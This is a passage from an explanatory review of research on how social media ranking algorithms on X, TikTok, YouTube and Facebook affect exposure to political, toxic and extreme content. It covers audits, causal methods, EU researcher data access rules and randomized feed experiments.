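| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | No clear change |

Toxic posts were amplified most in percentage terms, but they were rare, so their share rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Political posts had a much smaller percentage increase, but their share rose by 5.4 points. The estimated percentage increase for toxic posts is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 14% to 70%.

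The averages hide a large difference between users. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in For You, but there was no clear increase for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were over 20% more common for both groups, while left-leaning posts were 17% less common for right-leaning personas.

The two audits' findings on left-leaning users seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues found that these users saw fewer right-leaning authors, whereas the later audit found that they saw more right-leaning posts. This may be because the audits used different baselines. The first compared left-leaning accounts with balanced ones, while the second compared each account's recommended feed with its Following feed. Someone who follows mostly left-leaning accounts sees few right-leaning posts in the Following feed, so recommendations can increase that number and still leave it below what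 a balanced account would see.

The second audit's percentages combine the effects of ranking and of adding strangers' posts. Both audits also cover X around an unusually tense election two years ago. X has since published several versions of new ranking code, so the audits' percentages may not apply to the feed in late 2026.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok's For You feed has no comparable chronological version, so Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues compared accounts with opposite partisan viewing histories in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Nature, 2026). Each week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.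 A few skipped the first stage to serve as neutral accounts.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports results from 323 successful runs and more than 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

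These figures measure an asymmetry between two kinds of account, not amplification over an unranked feed. The asymmetry could arise because Republicans posted more videos, because their videos held people's attention better, or because the recommender favoured them for some other reason. The researchers tested 48 models that used likes, comments, shares and follower counts to predict the asymmetry, and it was substantially larger than any of them predicted. This suggests that popularity isn't the whole explanation. But a video's likes depend partly on how widely TikTok has already shown it, so the adjustment can't fully separate popularity from ranking.

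The training videos weren't perfectly matched either. The channels had similar numbers of followers and likes, but the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. If TikTok based its recommendations partly on that distinction, part of the difference could be due to style rather than party.

The researchers also classified videos by their transcripts, which were available for only 22.8% of the unique videos recommended, according to an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025). The partisan mix of these videos did not differ significantly from that of a large sample of the others. But transcripts miss political messages in images or tone of voice.

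### When half a million observations are a few dozen

Audits can collect so much data that weak results look certain. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, from July 2026, tested the common accusation that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one side in political disputes. The researchers followed 67 accounts for most of April 2026 and recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. To compare accounts of different sizes, they divided each video's views by the account's follower count.

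When the researchers calculated one figure for each account, they found no evidence that pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos differed in reach. The p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if none really existed, was 0.81. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, the p-value was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷, which made a difference look beyond doubt.

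The first calculation is wrong because the hourly readings aren't independent. If Ana's video has 5,000 views at noon, it will have at least 5,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. Weighing 25 people every hour for four days produces 2,400 measurements, but the sample is still only 25 people. The comparison of the two sides in the Israel–Palestine dispute also used only 25 accounts.

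The researchers demonstrated the error by randomly assigning the accounts to sides thousands of times, so that no real difference could exist. A sound test should report a significant difference in about 5% of these assignments. The account-level test did so in 4%, but the test that pooled all the hourly readings did so in 95%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account posted mostly in Arabic and had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, which lowers views per follower. Recording tended to begin within an hour of posting for pro-Palestinian videos but more than five days after posting for pro-Israel ones.

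In this study, if one account were picked at random from each side, the pro-Israel one would have the higher reach about 53% of the time. With so few accounts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. That range rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one, so the study doesn't establish that TikTok treats both sides equally. Views also reflect what audiences choose to watch, so even a clear gap wouldn't prove that TikTok had caused it.

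The same question applies to the other audits. The AI-agent audit recorded over 200,000 exposures, but its accounts shared only 14 personas. The researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling personas instead of posts, which is one reason the range for toxic posts is so wide. That range is more believable than a narrow one calculated as if all the exposures were independent.

### Artificial users and single tests

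Artificial accounts let researchers control the data a recommender has about a user, but they don't behave like people. Ye's accounts never reacted to anything, so X could tailor their feeds using only their follow lists and a few basic details. The TikTok accounts watched whatever came next, while a real person might swipe away an attack on their party after a second. Since viewing time influences TikTok's recommendations, an account that watches everything may signal an interest in videos that real users would skip.

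Language models can make more varied choices, but they may act out a stereotype of a conservative or a progressive. Accounts in the AI-agent audit also had to do something active at least once every five posts, which may be more than many people do. Comparing two feeds for the same account reduces this problem because the persona is the same in both, but the agent's choices still affect what For You recommends.

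All three of these audits used new accounts, so they provide little evidence about people a platform has observed for years. Accounts also drop out. The TikTok team attempted 567 runs and kept 323, losing others to bot detection and failed internet connections. The team reduced the risk of bias by pairing accounts with opposite politics and comparing the same number of videos from each.

Studying real users avoids these problems but introduces others. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used volunteers and found that the ranked feed gave far-left friends 22% more exposure among far-left participants. That estimate is based on only 51 far-left participants, and its plausible range is 5% to 43%. Volunteers who agree to share their feeds may also differ from other users.

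Journalists sometimes test a platform with a single account. Suppose a reporter registers as a 13-year-old and sees videos about self-harm within an hour. That proves the platform can recommend such videos to an account like this one, which may be enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show how many 13-year-olds have the same experience. Even if the account behaved exactly like a randomly chosen teenager, one hit in one attempt would be compatible with a true rate from 2.5% to 100%. With 10 hits in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 5% to 18%.

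Publication adds another bias, because a test in which nothing alarming happened rarely becomes a news story. Reporters can make their results more useful by deciding in advance how many accounts to run and what to count, and then reporting what happened on every account.

### Political skew is not the same as harm

Most of these audits found that right-leaning content got more exposure, on Twitter in 2020 and 2023 and on X and TikTok in 2024. This isn't necessarily a general property of recommenders, since the team that audited TikTok had earlier found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's US recommendations. A post also isn't harmful just because it leans right, and the measured skew includes calm posts about cutting taxes but excludes vicious insults about football players.

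The AI-agent audit shows that political slant and toxicity don't always increase together. For right-leaning personas, the For You feed contained about 25% more right-leaning posts than the Following feed, but no clear increase in toxic posts. A feed could also be balanced between parties and still contain many hateful posts from both.

The evidence on hostility is fairly consistent for Twitter and X. Milli and colleagues' study of real people in 2023 and the AI-agent audit in 2024 both found more hostile or polarizing posts in the ranked feed. On TikTok, both Republican and Democratic accounts saw more political attack videos than supportive ones, but there was no baseline, so this may only reflect what people post.

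The evidence on misinformation is more mixed. Ye and colleagues cite an observational study that found more low-credibility content in Twitter's ranked feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which they also cite, randomly assigned X users to one of the two feeds and found that For You provided less news but of better quality. A ranking can therefore expose people to more anger without exposing them to more unreliable news sites, so an audit of one doesn't measure the other.

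### What data researchers can get

A platform's logs can record who saw each post, in which feed, and whether a recommendation put it there. Outside researchers mostly work with what appears on a screen. They can run artificial accounts, record public view counts or ask volunteers to install a browser extension, but platforms can make each method harder. YouTube has closed an interface that earlier audits relied on, and stricter bot detection ended the TikTok team's data collection on 11 November 2024, although the researchers had planned to continue into January.

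Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API give approved researchers access to public posts and their total view counts. Researchers can use these totals to see which posts were popular, but not how many of the views came from recommendations.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to more data. It covers the large services with the strictest duties under the Act, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or minors. For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the platform. They can work for a university or a non-profit organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

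Access to non-public data goes through a regulator, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025:

1. The researchers apply through an EU online portal. They explain which data they need, why they need it and how they will keep it secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the application. For Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, that country is Ireland. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to request the data.
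3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
4. The platform provides the data, sometimes only inside a secure system that the researchers can't copy from. The researchers must make their results available to the public free of charge.

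The rules mention several kinds of data that would allow better measurements than the audits described here, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of platforms' internal experiments. Researchers could use the viewing records to count how many people saw Ana's post through the recommender, and to compare her post with thousands of others.

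Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to platform data, but it doesn't guarantee quick or complete access. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Article 40 also covers only data that a platform has. Researchers can't tell from exposure records alone what the same people would have seen without ranking, and the Act gives them no power to make a platform keep a random group of users on a chronological feed, as Twitter did in 2016.

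## Separating the ranking's part from users' own choices

Even if a platform kept some users on a chronological feed and they saw fewer hostile posts than everyone else, researchers would still disagree about how much of the difference to blame on the ranking. If Ben sees three furious posts about the water company in his feed every morning, the software put them there, but perhaps only because he opens every one.

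### What each side claims

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a leading statement of the demand-side view, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that most people see little false or extremist material, and that a small group with strong motives to look for it sees most of it. They also argue that algorithms on average push people towards more moderate content. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of those visits. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

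Budak and colleagues also warn against giving view counts without a total to compare them with. Facebook's 20 most viewed US posts in the first quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views, which was 0.04% of all US views that quarter. David Rothschild, a co-author, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

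Budak and colleagues still want platforms held accountable for what the heaviest consumers see and for the tools that let extremist channels gain subscribers and earn money. They caution that their evidence comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe, and that the problem may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube responded to criticism. Other researchers disagree about the size of the problem, and Scientific American cites another commentary in Nature that calls online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

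The other side of the dispute holds that people react to things they would rather not see, and that a feed ranked for engagement then shows them more of the same. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. It also fits an experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, which compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants, and they enjoyed them more. But afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

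The two sides are partly discussing different material. Budak and colleagues deal with misinformation and extremist content, and list divisive and sensational content as separate concerns that their article doesn't cover. Recommendations might lead very few people to extremist channels and still show millions of people more angry political content than they want. The sides also mean different things by "choice". What a user clicks in the moment may not be what they would choose if asked beforehand.

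### Why counting clicks on recommendations isn't enough

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks on recommendations overstates a recommender's effect. Suppose someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. That click is counted as the recommender's effect, even though a person buying gloves may well have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had suggested that recommenders generate roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity, but the true effect could be much smaller.

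According to *Systematic review*, most early studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content ignored personalisation. They typically started from a set of chosen videos and followed the recommendations from there, so they didn't show where actual users went.

To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched under a different recommendation rule. They can't observe this directly, but they can give several artificial accounts the same viewing history.

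### Bots that copy a real viewer

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used viewing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right material. Heavy viewers of far-right material were rare in the panel, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

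For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same information about all four. Then they separated:

1. One bot watched the person's next 60 videos.
2. One always took the first video in the sidebar, labelled "up next".
3. One picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
4. One picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

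The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel, with 0 as the average, and calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.14 and the "up next" bot's average 0.09. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.05 to the person. A negative gap would mean that the recommender led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

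The gap was positive on average for all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material a person watched, so the recommender had the strongest moderating effect on those who watched the most. The results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left videos. Viewers who had watched a burst of two to four far-right videos just before the bots separated generally went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in the person's interests rather than a push from YouTube.

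Another experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a user's interests do. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebars looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots started with 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history, the homepage took even longer to adjust, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

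These results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender on its own leads viewers towards extreme content. They apply to the period after 2019, when YouTube made changes that it said cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The panel also recorded only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days.

The experiment doesn't show what people would watch if there were no recommender. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random watches a far-right video 10% of the time, while a viewer who always picks one does so 100% of the time. The method would attribute the whole 90-point gap to the viewer's preference, even though the sidebar supplied every video. Without the sidebar, the viewer might have searched for similar videos or never found them. The same problem affects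 the first 60 videos, since earlier recommendations may have led the person to some of them.

### Subscriptions and outside links

Records of how people arrive at extremist videos help fill this gap. Budak and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen, Nyhan and others, who found that viewers of extremist YouTube channels had often subscribed to them or followed links from other sites. These viewers were also more likely than others to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations pointed to extremist channels.

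That last figure is a share of all recommendations, not the share of extremist views that began with one. At 0.4%, someone who sees 20 recommendations beside each of 50 videos would see four extremist recommendations out of 1,000. Most people would see fewer, because these recommendations went mainly to people who already watched extremist channels.

In an earlier study that Budak and colleagues cite, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube, and 36% came directly after another YouTube video. Recommendations could have led to some of the views in that 36%, so they may matter without being the main route to these videos. A subscription is better evidence of demand than a click, but it doesn't show how the subscriber first found the channel.

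Counting papers overstates how much independent evidence there is for the demand side, because some of the papers share authors. Brendan Nyhan co-wrote both the 2023 YouTube study and the article by Budak and colleagues, and Duncan Watts co-wrote that article and the counterfactual-bot study. This overlap is no reason to reject the findings, but replications from other teams would be useful.

### The amplification paradox

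Audits with artificial accounts had seemed to show otherwise. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, accounts trained on very left-wing or very right-wing videos got slightly more extreme recommendations as they followed one recommendation after another. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked how a recommender could favour extreme content without driving people to watch it.

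They built a simulation with 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each user had fixed tastes, and the extreme topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. For each user, the recommender found the ten users with the most similar viewing and suggested 20 videos that those ten had watched.

When simulated users picked at random from the suggestions, as many audit bots do, the recommendations drifted towards the extremes wherever the users started. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme videos. Even users who started on the far right chose no more far-right videos than they would have by picking from the whole catalogue according to taste.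 Compared with that baseline, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme content.

Both sets of findings can therefore be true. A bot that accepts every recommendation will end up at niche material that most people would skip. The model does not depend on the content being political, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

They compare their model to an existence proof, which shows that an explanation is possible but not that it is correct for YouTube. They tried only one main set of values. The model's users never change their minds, which rules out radicalisation from the start. The baseline assumes people can choose from the whole catalogue, but on a real platform a viewer may not know a channel exists until the recommender suggests it.

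### When people reply to what they dislike

X's ranked feed conflicts with the values users say they hold. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds.

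A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared only posts from accounts that a participant followed, so strangers' posts couldn't distort the result.

X's ranking favoured posts that expressed respect for rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, dependability, universal concern and nature. Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare this pattern with what people said they cared about. The correlation is 1 if the feed boosts values in the same order that a person ranks them, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

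The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The ranking's preferences didn't, with an average of −0.15. The averages for each party were:

| What the researchers compared with a person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
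| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values people thought the ranking amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies did not follow this pattern, especially among Democrats, and X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop. Suppose Cleo cares about nature and follows a local politician who mocks environmental rules. She never likes the politician's posts, but she argues under them. The ranking system predicts from her replies that she is likely to reply again, so it shows her more of these posts, and her new replies feed back into its predictions.

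The loop is plausible, and it agrees with what Nikita Bier said about angry replies while explaining X's changes. But Epstein and colleagues say they haven't tested it causally. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, and the extension captured 961 actions with labelled values, from 149 people. That implies only about 65 replies, too few to say much about each party.

The gap between the parties may have a simpler explanation. The main analysis appears to compare everyone's values with a single pattern of amplification, estimated from all participants. If that pattern favours tradition and security, it will fit the average Republican's values better than the average Democrat's, even if nobody's own replies affect their feed. Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X fitted Republicans' values better. Cleo's feed may therefore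 reflect other people's choices more than her own. 404 Media quotes Epstein as saying that the cause could be a larger supply of right-wing posts, or that Democrats could be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

Most of what people see can still fit their values when the correlation is negative. If 70% of the posts available to Cleo were about caring for others and 30% about tradition, the ranking could change the mix to 65% and 35%. That would amplify tradition, but her feed would still be mostly about caring.

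Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the data in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up about 93% of the recorded actions, matched people's values. The data support the narrower claim that one heavily weighted action is a poor guide to what people want. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, argues in the article that values "should be just as informative to the platforms as engagement". Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could create their own echo chambers.

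### Facebook's funnel

On Facebook, researchers with access to internal data could compare what people might have seen with what they saw. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They measured the audience for political news at three stages:

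- The potential audience consists of people who could have seen a story because a friend, Page or group of theirs had posted it.
- The exposed audience consists of people who saw it after Facebook had ranked their feeds.
- The engaged audience consists of people who reacted to it, for instance by clicking or commenting.

González-Bailón and colleagues measured how separate liberal and conservative audiences were at each stage, from 0 (everyone sees the same sources) to 1 (no overlap). A rise between the potential and exposed audiences suggests that ranking contributes to segregation, and a further rise among engaged users suggests that their choices do too. They reported that segregation was high and rose at both steps. Most of the misinformation that fact-checkers had identified was in a part of the news system that had an almost entirely conservative audience and no liberal counterpart.

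In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, former Facebook researcher Solomon Messing disputes the first rise, which appears when the researchers group stories by website but not when they look at individual links. Suppose 100 liberals see one New York Times column and 100 conservatives see another. The audience scores 0 (perfectly mixed) by website but 1 (completely divided) by article. Sites such as YouTube and Yahoo carry material for both sides, so if the ranking places their links lower for any reason, the remaining websites look more partisan even if no single article has a more partisan audience.

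Messing's objection is persuasive, because people see articles rather than whole websites, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that website data understate segregation. On average, segregation did not rise after ranking, but it rose slightly for links posted by users and Pages and fell for links posted in groups.

Messing isn't neutral, since he co-wrote a 2015 Facebook study that attributed more of the separation to individual choices than to ranking. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) contrasts the findings from 2020 with that study and with research on Google Search, which reached a similar conclusion. Messing concedes that the 2015 study drew fair criticism for ignoring how Facebook recommends friends.

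The same problem affects the first stage of the 2020 funnel. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Pages and groups drove much of the segregation (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*). Joining a group is a choice, but Facebook also recommends groups, Pages and friends. Those recommendations partly shape the potential audience, so the step from potential to exposed audience measures only what feed ranking added afterwards.

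### A platform of artificial users

If the same problems appeared on a platform with no ranking, that would be strong evidence that users' own choices contribute to them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to simulate such a platform in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They created 500 artificial users with ages, incomes, beliefs and party loyalties taken from a US election survey, and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to decide what each would do. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about news stories, reposted and followed one another.

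They soon sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follow links staying within a political group. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg explain that reposts also introduce users to accounts they may then follow, so if people repost in a partisan way, the network itself becomes partisan. The researchers conclude that the problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms".

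But their platform did have a simple one. Each user's timeline contained five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers, and the model favoured strangers' posts that had already received many reposts. When Larooij and Törnberg showed the strangers' posts newest first instead, the results changed unevenly:

| Result | Popular strangers' posts favoured | Strangers' posts newest first |
|---|---|---|
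| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most followed user | 203 | 56 |

The separation between parties didn't shrink, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. In the simulation, then, favouring popular posts caused much of the inequality but not the partisan sorting, which partly supports each side of the dispute.

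The simulation shows that partisan following and reposting are enough to divide a network of language-model agents without a partisan ranking, but it can't show that people behave as the agents do. Like those in the AI-agent audit of X, the agents may act out partisan stereotypes, which would exaggerate the sorting. Two other language models gave similar patterns, which makes a quirk of GPT-4o-mini less likely, but all three probably learned from similar text. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses such agents more modestly, to compare possible changes to a platform cheaply before researchers test them on people.

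### Why the two parts don't add up

There is no single split between the effect of ranking and the effect of users' own choices, such as 30% and 70%. For example, suppose Ben would see 10 hostile posts a day in a neutral feed and open 10% of them.

| | Ben opens 10% | Ben opens 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral feed, 10 hostile posts | 1 opened | 2 opened |
| Ranked feed, 20 hostile posts | 2 opened | 4 opened |

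With both the ranked feed and a stronger taste for hostility, Ben opens three more posts than he would with neither. Ranking alone would add one and taste alone would add one, but he opens the third only when both are present. The effect of ranking therefore depends on the starting point. It adds one post if we start from the top left of the table, where he has neither, and two if we start from the Ben who already likes hostile posts.

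The table also treats each part as fixed, but on a real platform the parts change each other. If Ben opens four hostile posts today, the ranking is more likely to show him others tomorrow, and a steady supply may change what he finds interesting and whom he follows. Budak and colleagues accept that these loops make it harder for researchers to separate demand from algorithms, but they also write that demand is "the most important factor" in exposure to false and extremist content. Their evidence supports that claim for how people reach extremist channels today, but gives less support for it as an account of how people came to want those channels.

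Measuring such a loop at one moment can even give the wrong direction for its effect. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated people who followed recommendations to different degrees. At the end of the simulation, those who relied on recommendations more could appear to have more varied consumption. But each user's consumption narrowed over time, however much they relied on recommendations.

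Experiments can change the recommendations and let people respond, which avoids having to divide responsibility between the ranking and users. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched or skipped a YouTube video and then chose the next from four suggestions, for up to five videos. In one version, three of the four suggestions mostly shared the politics of the last video, and in the other, two did. Random picks would produce 75% and 50% like-minded viewing, so any departure from those figures reflects what viewers prefer. The difference between the two groups shows the effect of changing the recommendations after people have made their own choices, but five videos are too few to show how years of recommendations might have shaped viewers' preferences.

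## Finding out what the extra reach does

Five videos can't reveal much about lasting effects, but several research teams have changed people's real feeds for weeks or months and measured the effects. A post like Ana's could convince people that the tap water is unsafe, lead them to follow her, or prompt a neighbour to write a furious post about the water company. Researchers need separate evidence for each of these effects.

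### From exposure to effect

Suppose 30% of the 10,000 people who saw Ana's warning now think the water is unsafe, and 25% of similar people who never saw it think the same. Her post then changed about 500 minds (5% of 10,000), not 3,000. Similar people are hard to find, because the recommender showed the post to people who were likely to care about the subject, and many of them may already have been worried.

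Random assignment solves this problem. Researchers can randomly give people a ranked or a chronological feed to test the ranking as a whole, or move one kind of post up or down to test exposure to that kind of post. Both designs compare individuals on the same platform, so they can't detect an effect that reaches everyone, such as a general rise in angry posts.

Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes follow the same people over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large surveys of Americans, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, with tracking of respondents' online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against a large average effect, but it concerns time on a platform rather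 than exposure to particular falsehoods, so it could miss a strong effect on the few people who see many of them.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

The best-known feed experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there.

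They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Ranking was thus associated with more incivility on Facebook but less content from untrustworthy sources, so whether the ranked feed was better depends on which of these one cares about.

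None of this had a significant effect on polarization, political knowledge, or the other main attitudes the researchers measured. Meta has cited this study and related ones as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

### What Meta changed during the experiment

The ranked feed used as the comparison differed from Facebook's usual one because the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, when Meta was using its "break the glass" measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes to the feed and point out that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

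In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) uses a leaked congressional memo he helped write to describe some of the changes. One reduced the distribution of suspected hate speech and incitement in proportion to the software's confidence, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. The memo covers only 12 of the 63 measures, and the public still doesn't know when most of the others were in force.

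A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the share was 10% in the chronological feed, it was 5.9% in the ranked one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 7.8% without them (5.9/0.76). The gap between the feeds would have shrunk by almost half, but the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content.

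The true correction could be smaller, because only a little over half of the experiment came after election day, or larger, because Meta had started tightening its moderation before the election. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with repeated violations.

According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a continuing exchange about the collaboration, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

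The critics are right that readers needed to know the ranking system changed partway through the experiment, which they couldn't learn from a general warning about other ranking systems. The changes don't invalidate the comparison between the two groups, since Meta assigned people to them at random, but they do limit what can be concluded from it. The experiment found no effect on attitudes from replacing a temporarily cleaned-up feed with a chronological one, which is weak evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

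### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues could only test what happens when people used to a ranked feed lose it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people used to a chronological feed switch to a ranked one. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The polling company YouGov recruited active US users, about three quarters of whom were using For You. Working without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

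Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed, which gave them two experiments.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The mix of posts also differed:

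| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest change was the loss of news from both liberal and conservative outlets. Gauthier and colleagues compared each person's two feeds and estimated that conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3%. As in the earlier audits of X, posts from strangers may account for some of the difference.

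The effects on people, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (borderline) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No clear change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No clear change |
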